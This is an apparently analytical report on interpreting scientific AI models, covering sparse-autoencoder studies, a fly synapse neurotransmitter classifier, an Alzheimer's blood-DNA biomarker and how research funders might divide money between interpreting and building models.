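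The preparation step, known as whitening, uses control cells, which nobody has treated or altered. In its standard form it replaces each activation x by

x′ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation of the control cells, the columns of U are the directions in which those cells vary, and Λ contains the variance along each direction. Suppose control cells have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and silencing a gene shifts the activation by 2 in both. After whitening, the shifts are 0.2 and 4. An autoencoder that minimises squared error would otherwise spend most of its features on the first direction, where cells differ anyway. The drawback is that whitening also amplifies noise in directions where control cells hardly vary.

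Donhauser and colleagues used this method to retrieve cell types, genetic alterations, and the subtle changes in cell shape that followed human-interpretable interventions. These are recoveries, because the researchers already knew what had happened to the cells. A feature that grouped two genes with no known connection would be a new pattern, and biologists could test it by silencing both genes.

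*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* tests rediscovery more systematically. The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of DINOv3, a general-purpose image transformer, without using concept labels. They then looked for features that matched labelled objects in photographs of everyday scenes. They counted an object as found if its best feature had an average precision of at least 0.3. Average precision measures how well a feature ranks the image patches that show the object above the others, and a perfect score is 1.

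| Method | Mean average precision | Objects found |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (sorting patches into clusters) | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| TopK autoencoder with nested dictionaries | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The autoencoders had more chances to match an object because they had 16,384 features, compared with 256 principal components. But k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst, although it was limited to one cluster per patch. On fish, the best type of autoencoder found 7 of 10 body parts by the same standard, and it found common parts more reliably than rare ones. That is a drawback for discovery, since a structure that biologists have overlooked may well be rare.

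In both tests, the researchers picked the matching feature afterwards, using labels they had kept out of training. InterPLM matches features with Swiss-Prot in the same way. Such matches can easily arise by accident. If each of 16,384 features has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeming to match a given trait, at least one almost certainly will. If the researchers have to name five features before they see the labels, the chance that at least one seems to match is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Scoring the chosen feature on fresh images removes most accidental matches, but it doesn't solve the larger problem that someone looking for an unknown trait has no labels to pick the feature with.

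A third test, on *Heliconius* butterflies, comes closer to real discovery. Some subspecies of *H. erato* and *H. melpomene* have evolved nearly identical wings, and experts tell them apart by small details. The researchers trained autoencoders on 24,800 butterfly images and ranked the features by

selectivity = 2 |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images of each subspecies and U is the number of pairs in which the feature is stronger in the first. With 50 images of each there are 2,500 pairs, so a feature that is stronger in 2,375 of them scores 0.9. Only after the ranking did an expert on the team compare the top five features for each of three pairs of mimics with the known traits. The top feature matched one every time, as did 60% to 100% of the top five. One matched the fringe of the hindwing, and another the position of a red patch on the forewing. An image that seemed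 to contradict a third feature turned out to be a mislabelled butterfly.

The butterfly test is better evidence than the other two that the method could find something new, because the only labels used for the ranking were subspecies names, which a biologist with an open question would also have. The test still depends on the judgement of an expert who knew what to look for, and people readily see patterns in random features of language models. It would be stricter if low-ranked features were mixed in and the expert couldn't see the ranks. The study claims no new biology and leaves the search for unknown traits to future work.

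### Differences between fly synapses

IFP's description of the synapse classifier fits *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024). Nerve cells communicate by releasing chemicals called neurotransmitters. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain with electron microscopes, but the images don't directly show which neurotransmitter a synapse releases, and human experts can't reliably tell. Identifying the neurotransmitter by experiment can take weeks for each cell type, and biologists know it for only about 700 of some 7,000 types in the central brain.

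Eckstein and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 640-nanometre image cubes around synapses whose neurotransmitter was known. On neurons not used in training, it identified the correct neurotransmitter out of six for 87% of synapses and, by majority vote across each neuron's synapses, for 94% of neurons. Accuracy stayed high when the test synapses came from other brain regions or other developmental groups of neurons, so the network was probably responding to the synapses themselves and not to their location.

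To find out what it was responding to, the researchers first tried standard attribution methods, which mark the pixels that influenced a decision. The marked areas were too large and variable to interpret. Even a precise mark would show where the network looked but not what it found there. (*Automatic classification and neurotransmitter prediction of synapses in electron microscopy*, a study of the sea squirt *Ciona*, did use an attribution method called Grad-CAM to look for important features.)

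They then made counterfactual images, which show how the same synapse might look if it released a different neurotransmitter. A generator network converts an image of an acetylcholine synapse, for example, into an image of a GABA synapse, while a second network is trained to distinguish the generated GABA images from real ones. The generator must also be able to reverse the change, which encourages it to preserve the synapse's angle and position. The researchers kept only pairs in which the classifier assigned the real and generated images to their intended classes.

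The generator can still make unnecessary changes. To find those that mattered, the researchers combined the real image x_R with the counterfactual x_C:

x_H = m·x_R + (1 − m)·x_C,

where the mask m is 1 for pixels from the real image and 0 for the others. They looked for the smallest mask that returned the hybrid x_H to the original class. A person then compared the two images within that area and recorded a difference only if it appeared in both directions. For example, turning GABA into acetylcholine brightened the cleft, the narrow gap between the cells, and the reverse darkened it.

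None of this comes from research on language models. The method works with the classifier's inputs and outputs, so nobody has to interpret activations or know how the network represents a synapse. People do need to be able to read the inputs, however. A redrawn synapse is easy to compare with the original, but a redrawn stretch of DNA would be much harder to interpret.

Differences in generated images could be artefacts of the generator, so the researchers also measured real images. Annotators who didn't know the predicted neurotransmitter outlined the structures in 222 images. Acetylcholine synapses had brighter clefts than GABA and glutamate synapses. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles (the packets that hold the neurotransmitter) than GABA synapses. They also had darker T-bars (T-shaped structures at the release site) than acetylcholine synapses. All p-values were 0.001 or lower.

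The vesicle result is less certain than its p-value suggests. It treats 2,535 vesicles from about 137 images as independent. If vesicles from the same synapse had a correlation of 0.2, they would carry only as much information as

2,535 / (1 + 17.5 × 0.2) ≈ 560

independent ones. The difference may well survive this correction, but a comparison of averages per synapse, or per neuron, would be safer.

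The blind measurements take these differences beyond the "noticed" level, but not quite to confirmation on independent data, because the images came from the same fly brain as the training data. The brightness of a cleft may depend on how a laboratory stains the tissue. The researchers also had lower-resolution images of part of a second fly's brain, and a classifier they trained on those images was right for 78% of synapses. The second brain therefore also contains visible signs of the neurotransmitter, but they may not be the same ones. Measuring clefts and T-bars there would show whether they are. A stronger test would be to change which neurotransmitter a neuron makes and check whether its synapses change as predicted.

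The differences also explain only part of what the network does. A simple classifier that used three of them reached a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on acetylcholine, GABA and glutamate, compared with 0.33 for guessing. This figure is rough because the test set had only about 44 images, but it is far below the network's accuracy.

The same laboratory later used counterfactuals to investigate why the classifier usually predicted dopamine for Kenyon cells, which help flies process smells and actually release acetylcholine. Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?* describes a method that tries 100 mask sizes and scores each one, favouring small changes to the image that have a large effect on the classifier. The researchers examined 100 high-scoring images in which the method had altered Kenyon cell synapses so that the classifier predicted acetylcholine instead of dopamine. Three of the common changes were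 already known to distinguish the two neurotransmitters in other cells. Kenyon cells therefore seem to look like dopamine cells, to the extent that the classifier's training examples are typical.

One change was in the length of the cleft. In flies, a longer cleft goes with more receiving neurons, so the Funke Lab proposes counting those neurons in the existing wiring map. This would be a good test because the count doesn't depend on the classifier or the generated images.

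### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The Alzheimer's claim has been tested on a small, separate group of patients. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described an analysis of Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. Pleiades processes DNA together with its methylation, small chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente trained another network to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades' activations for these fragments. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

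The tools came directly from language-model research, and they suit Pleiades because it was first trained to predict the next token. Linear probes on the last layer recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its position in the genome less well. The length result means little, because any model that reads a sequence can easily track its length. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to measure how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all of them correlated strongly with fragment length. This was a surprise, because earlier research on Alzheimer's had pointed to methylation.

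Fragment length has a biological meaning because DNA in a cell winds around protein spools. About 147 letters fit on one spool, or 167 with the short linker beside it. Goodfire found that fragments of increasing length lie along a U-shaped curve in Pleiades' activations, and that the curve changes near these values. But the post describes 167 as a point of lowest curvature in one place and as a peak in another, so the curve is weak support for the claim.

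The main test did not use Pleiades. Goodfire computed seven simple statistics of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements for 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. To avoid picking accidental differences, Goodfire repeated the selection on 100 random resamples and kept the 11 measurements chosen in at least 90 of them. Resampling can't remove a quirk of the whole group, so the result depends on an independent test on 25 people from another cohort, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. Goodfire also built classifiers from other kinds of measurement in the same way.

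| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance on independent data, which gives the pattern some confirmation. The claim that it generalises better than methylation is less certain. Goodfire reports no interval for the difference of 0.23 between the two classifiers. If their errors were independent, the widths of their separate intervals would imply a standard error of about 0.16 for the difference, too large to rule out chance, but the errors aren't independent because both classifiers were tested on the same people.

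A confounder could also produce the result. For example, if clinics left patients' blood standing longer than healthy volunteers' blood, white blood cells could burst in the tube and add their own DNA, changing the mix of fragment lengths. Goodfire ranked the measurements within each person to reduce differences between batches, but acknowledges that fragment length may reflect such confounders and not the disease. It also tested the classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease, where the classifier did no better than chance (0.51). This is some evidence that the classifier doesn't detect a general sign of brain disease, but it might also have failed because the samples were collected differently.

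*Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (2026) describes several cancer tests that already use fragment size. Goodfire says the novelty of its biomarker is in applying this measure systematically to Alzheimer's. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. But its research post describes the result as an early proof of concept, which fits the evidence better. Goodfire has begun testing larger cohorts. Confirming the result by experiment would mean identifying the process that shortens the fragments and showing, perhaps in cultured cells, that disturbing this process changes their length.

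### Whether a simpler analysis would have been enough

A sceptic could accept these findings but doubt that they required interpreting a neural network. The final Alzheimer's classifier is a logistic regression on ordinary statistics. Someone who knew the cancer research could have tried fragment length from the start. Vesicles are also an obvious thing to measure, since experts already use their shape to tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses in larger animals.

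The synapse researchers partly answer this by pointing out that some of the differences in vesicle size were smaller than a pixel. They think a person comparing unpaired images would almost certainly have missed them, though a program that measured thousands of vesicles might have found them. In both studies, researchers got ideas about what to measure from the model, and Peng and colleagues see the same role for autoencoders. To show that the model's contribution matters, researchers have to compare these ideas with those from a simpler method.

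Goodfire's comparison of fragment length with methylation doesn't show whether Pleiades was needed to find fragment length, because it compares measurements rather than ways of choosing them. An analyst without access to Pleiades could test this by ranking all the standard measurements of DNA in blood, including those from cancer research, on the same 81 people. If fragment length ranked first, the model was unnecessary. If methylation ranked first but fragment length then did better in a large new cohort, Pleiades had supplied something that the simpler analysis missed.

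For synapses, one team could use the counterfactual images while another measured the size, brightness and shape of every visible structure in the same labelled images. Each team would submit, say, 20 differences, and annotators would check all 40 in another fly's brain without knowing which team proposed each one. A third entry could come from the method in *Self-Supervised Learning of Synapse Types from EM Images* (Shetty and Huang, 2025), which groups fly synapses without using type labels. It assumes only that nearby synapses in the same neuron are probably more alike than synapses from different cells.

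The image study's comparison with k-means and principal components partly addresses this, but every method in it started from DINOv3's activations. The comparison therefore shows that autoencoders are a good way to read that network, but doesn't show that biologists need the network. It also covers only the everyday scenes. The butterfly test would be the best place to add a simpler method for comparison, such as ranking standard measurements of wing colour and pattern by the same selectivity formula. If the same traits ranked highest, a biologist could skip the network for this question and reserve it for traits that nobody knows how to measure.

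## How funders might divide support between interpreting models and building them

Comparisons like these cost money that funders could spend on new data or a new model. IFP wants funders to pay for both interpreting and building models, but doesn't say what share each should get. Its main recommendations all concern building: generate datasets, encourage new algorithms, teach scientists to train models, and provide computing power. It discusses interpretation briefly, proposes no budget for it, and gives one example to copy, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF).

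### The National Deep Inference Fabric

NDIF is a free computing service for studying the inner workings of large AI models. It keeps openly available models loaded on its machines, and researchers send it short programs that read or change activations while a model runs. Many researchers can use the same loaded copy at once. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF* that this saves money because a language model with 530 billion parameters fills about a terabyte of processor memory, and on an ordinary supercomputer every team has to load its own copy. Their survey of interpretability papers found that most of those published since February 2023 studied models far weaker than the best open ones, perhaps partly because of such obstacles.

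The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to set up the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists a period from May 2024 to April 2028 and $6.2 million committed by August 2025. NDIF's software, NNsight, is available worldwide, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the computers.

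NSF presented the project as a way to study language models, but the software also works with other architectures if they are written in PyTorch, a common programming framework. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows three language models and an image generator, and offers to load others on demand. NDIF could therefore probably host a protein or fluid model, although none of the four examples is a scientific model.

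The need for such a service is less clear for scientific models. At the same precision as the 530-billion-parameter model, the largest Evo 2 model takes up about 80 gigabytes, Walrus takes up 2.6 gigabytes and Geneformer takes up 0.6. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion parameters manageable for a laboratory with high-end processors, and all three are smaller than that. Lu and colleagues studied three structure predictors on a single workstation.

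Researchers have more often been short of storage and labelled data than of processor time. MacMillan and Ouellette left out GraphCast's edge vectors to save storage, and the node vectors from one layer alone fill about 2.4 terabytes at two bytes per number. For Walrus, nobody had labelled the parts of the simulated flows. A scientific version of NDIF would be most useful if it put storing activations, labelled test cases, trained autoencoders and untrained copies of models ahead of providing processor time.

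### What funders pay for now

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has an interpretability programme, but it is for language models. In 2026 it invited proposals, due on 26 May, for projects of $300,000 to $1 million lasting one to three years. Schmidt Sciences sought methods that detect when a language model misleads its users and that make it more truthful. The call excludes "applications in AI for science" and "distilling knowledge from models" unless the work also addresses deception. A separate call, due on 17 May, offered up to $5 million per project for research on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The programmes listed in Schmidt Sciences' *AI & Advanced Computing* include one that trains young researchers to use AI in their work, but none for interpreting scientific models.

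Biohub paid for a model and its interpretation together. *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* describes autoencoders for every layer of all three ESMC models. For one layer of each model, Biohub also trained 30 versions with different dictionary sizes and limits on active features, so outsiders can check whether a finding depends on those settings. The features for about 6.8 billion proteins are available as an open dataset, sorted into 7.7 million clusters by feature similarity, according to *ESM Atlas* in the Registry of Open Data on AWS. Biohub announced the release without a budget, so funders can't use it as a precedent for how to divide money between building models and interpreting them.

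Public money in the United States goes mostly to building and using models. The largest programme is the Department of Energy's (DOE) Genesis Mission. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that DOE awarded over $320 million for it in December 2025. In March 2026, DOE offered $293 million for teams to apply AI to more than 20 national challenges. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026), does not mention interpretability. DOE had allocated $250 million of this by July, including $60 million for a single nuclear energy project, according to FedScoop. NSF announced another $83 million in July for shared data systems, some of which will prepare scientific data for AI.

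The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) commits up to £137 million. It supports automated laboratories and has three further pillars: data, computing, and people and culture. The £137 million is a small part of public spending on AI. Government Technology's *UKRI launches AI Strategy* reports that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion over four years. The government also helped award £4.8 million to 23 projects on how research works, including how AI affects it. These projects study scientists and institutions rather than what a model has learned.

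None of these programmes announces a budget for interpreting scientific models, though some of their projects may include such work. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* gives figures that add up to 278 selected projects. Any team that builds a protein model could use part of its grant to probe it, so total spending on interpretation is unknown. Funders who want to set a ratio between interpreting models and building them could first ask their current grantees how much they spend on interpretation.

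### When reading a model is worth the money

An interpretability project leads to a discovery only if the model has learned something that scientists don't know, researchers can extract it, and tests outside the model confirm it. Its expected value is

E = p_learned × p_extracted × p_confirmed × V,

where each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, and V is the value of a confirmed finding. The project is a good use of money if E exceeds what the same amount would achieve if spent on data or a new model.

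Suppose a funder has $1 million and a large genome model already exists. Every number in this example is invented except the cost of a training run. Let the probabilities be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and let a confirmed finding be worth $50 million. Then

E = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $50 million = $1.5 million.

The funder could instead contribute the $1 million to a new model. IFP estimates that the final training run of Evo 2 would have cost about $10 million if NVIDIA had not provided the processors. If a new model at that price has a 40% chance of success and would be worth $40 million, each million spent on it returns

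0.4 × $40 million / 10 = $1.6 million.

The two options are almost equal, so the choice depends on how wrong each guess could be. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Invented input | Low | Central | High | Value of reading the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned something unknown | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $0.25–3.0 million |
| Researchers can extract it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | $0.75–3.0 million |
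| Tests confirm it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $0.9–2.4 million |
| Value of a confirmed finding | $25 million | $50 million | $100 million | $0.75–3.0 million |

Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the answer. The chance that the model has learned something unknown therefore matters most, since it has the widest range. That range is invented too, but it is wide because models differ in how well they do their tasks. Single-cell models predict the effect of silencing a gene no better than an average does, which suggests a value near the bottom of the range. Structure predictors are very good at their task, so a much higher value might be right for them.

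The formula counts only discoveries. If the project also warned doctors or forecasters about cases in which the model is unreliable, and those warnings were worth another $200,000, reading would come out slightly ahead. For a model that people already rely on, the warnings could justify the project even with no chance of a discovery.

The $10 million estimate for building a model is probably too low as well, because it covers only computing for the final run, not the data, salaries or earlier experiments. If those cost another $10 million, the return on building would fall to $0.8 million per million spent, about half the return on interpreting.

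The comparison is different for models that are cheap to train. GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, trained on 32 processors for five days, which IFP estimates cost about $10,000. With a million dollars, a team could spend $200,000 on training 20 versions with different restrictions and the rest on finding out which of them learned the physics in a readable form. Liu and colleagues did something similar with their small orbit models. But GenCast was only this cheap because its developers could use the ERA5 dataset, which others had already paid for. In a field without such a dataset, the data could cost far more than the training.

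### The case for each side

Data stay useful for longer than most interpretations. The Protein Data Bank dates from 1971 and researchers still train new models on it, whereas an autoencoder's features belong to one layer of one network. New data can also supply information that a model lacks, which interpretation can't. The linear model that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained on silencing experiments from another cell line was successful, which is a reason to pay for more such experiments rather than search existing single-cell models for causes they may never have learned.

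However, funders can use interpretation to decide which data to buy. For example, if the single-cell models failed because of their training task, spending millions to measure more cells would be a waste. The proposed two-model comparison would cost much less. Large models are also cheaper to study than to train. A $500,000 interpretation project would cost 5% as much as Evo 2's final training run.

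IFP also reports that some observers expect general-purpose models to overtake specialised ones, because methods that make good use of growing computing power have tended to beat methods designed for one domain. IFP replies that specialised models are useful now, and that scientists will need the new datasets whichever kind of model proves better. The second point is convincing, but it is a reason to fund data, not specialised models or their interpretation.

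If the objection is right and general-purpose models replace specialised ones, the lasting value of interpretability funding will depend on what it produced. A confirmed finding stays useful after the model that suggested it is replaced. If short DNA fragments in the blood do indicate Alzheimer's disease, for example, doctors could measure them without Pleiades. A labelled dictionary of Pleiades' features would lose most of its value once a better model replaced Pleiades, but researchers could still use test cases with known answers on the new model. A funder who expects general-purpose models to replace specialised ones should therefore favour laboratory tests and reusable test cases over catalogues of one model's features.

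A finding from a biological model that helps someone design a medicine could also help design a more harmful virus, so funders should require a risk assessment before release, as Biohub did for its autoencoders.

### Four ways to arrange the money

| Arrangement | Closest precedent | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of each model grant | Biohub's joint release | The builders know the model | Pays for every model, whatever it has learned |
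| Shared infrastructure | NDIF | Teams avoid repeating each other's work | Doesn't pay for laboratory tests |
| Separate programme | Schmidt Sciences | Independent researchers and specialist reviewers | May reward new methods more than new science |
| Staged funding | DOE's two phases | Stops weak projects early | Depends on a reliable first test |

A fixed share for interpretation is easy to administer and lets the builders save activations and intermediate versions during training, but they also have a reason to present their model's features favourably. If the share were five percent of the cost of the final training run, it would be $500,000 for Evo 2 and $500 for GenCast, although GenCast isn't a thousand times easier to interpret. A share of the whole grant, including salaries and data, would vary less. Funders could instead require every grantee to publish the model's weights, an untrained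 copy and the data needed to repeat the main tests. This would cost little and let outsiders run the controls that many of the studies lacked.

Shared infrastructure would make results easier to compare, because researchers could test competing methods on the same activations and labels. But a funder might pay for it before anyone knows which models are worth studying, and it would draw work toward whichever models it hosts. Shared infrastructure makes most sense for a model that many groups already use, such as ESM-2 or GraphCast.

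A separate programme could pay for the validation experiments that don't fit easily into a computing budget. Ten projects of the size Schmidt Sciences funds would cost between $3 million and $10 million, and the upper figure is about what Evo 2's final run cost. Schmidt Sciences asks for interpretability tools that outperform methods with no access to the model's weights, and that rule would be worth copying. It would have required Pleiades to include a comparison with an ordinary analysis of blood DNA, which is missing.

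The other idea is a blind competition. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes one in which teams must detect deceptive behaviour that they don't know about in advance. In a scientific version, one team would invent a law, simulate data from it and train a model until it predicts well under new conditions. Other teams would receive the model and try to state the law. The share of teams that succeed would give funders a first estimate of p_extracted, which is otherwise a guess. The estimate would probably be optimistic, since real biology is messier than a simulation.

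Staged funding addresses the most uncertain input in the example. DOE's Genesis call offers $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months in its first phase, and $6 million to $15 million over three years in its second. Teams that succeed in the first phase can compete for the second, and DOE's *The Genesis Mission* lists 17 December 2026 as their application deadline. First-phase teams have to evaluate the scientific merit of their approach, according to MIT. A first stage for interpretability could be much smaller, because it would only have to test whether the model has learned the mechanism.

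Suppose that such a test costs $100,000 of the $1 million in the example. It passes 80% of the models that have learned something unknown and, by mistake, 20% of those that haven't. The chance that a model has learned something and passes is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance that it has learned nothing and passes is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A pass therefore raises the probability that the model has learned something from 0.30 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The funder spends the remaining $900,000 on reading the model if it passes and on building a new one if it fails. Reading a model that has learned something is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $50 million = $5 million per million spent, so if returns are proportional to spending, the expected value is

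0.9 × (0.24 × $5 million + 0.62 × $1.6 million) ≈ $1.97 million.

That is better than the $1.6 million from building without a test, even though the test is wrong one time in five. If the test were no better than a coin toss, the funder would do best to ignore the result and build, and the cost of the test would reduce the return to $1.44 million.

No existing test directly measures whether a model has learned something scientists don't already know, so researchers can only look for signs of it. They can compare the model with simple baselines on interventions it hasn't seen, or alter its inputs to see whether it follows physical laws or repeats familiar patterns, as Masters and colleagues did with CDK2. They can also probe for known mechanisms, using an untrained copy of the model as a control. A model that fails all of these checks is unlikely to contain a new law. Passing is weaker evidence,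 because the model may have learned only what is already in textbooks.

A good model can also fail a single test, much as the inductive bias probe did not detect what the Othello transformer had learned in pretraining. Funders should therefore stop a project only when the model fails several different tests. They could run the first stage in a separate programme, so that the people who built the model don't also judge it. If the model fails, the same tests can help funders decide what to support next. If a single-cell model can't predict the effect of silencing a gene, for instance, they would have a reason to pay for a trial on cells with silenced genes before paying for a larger model.
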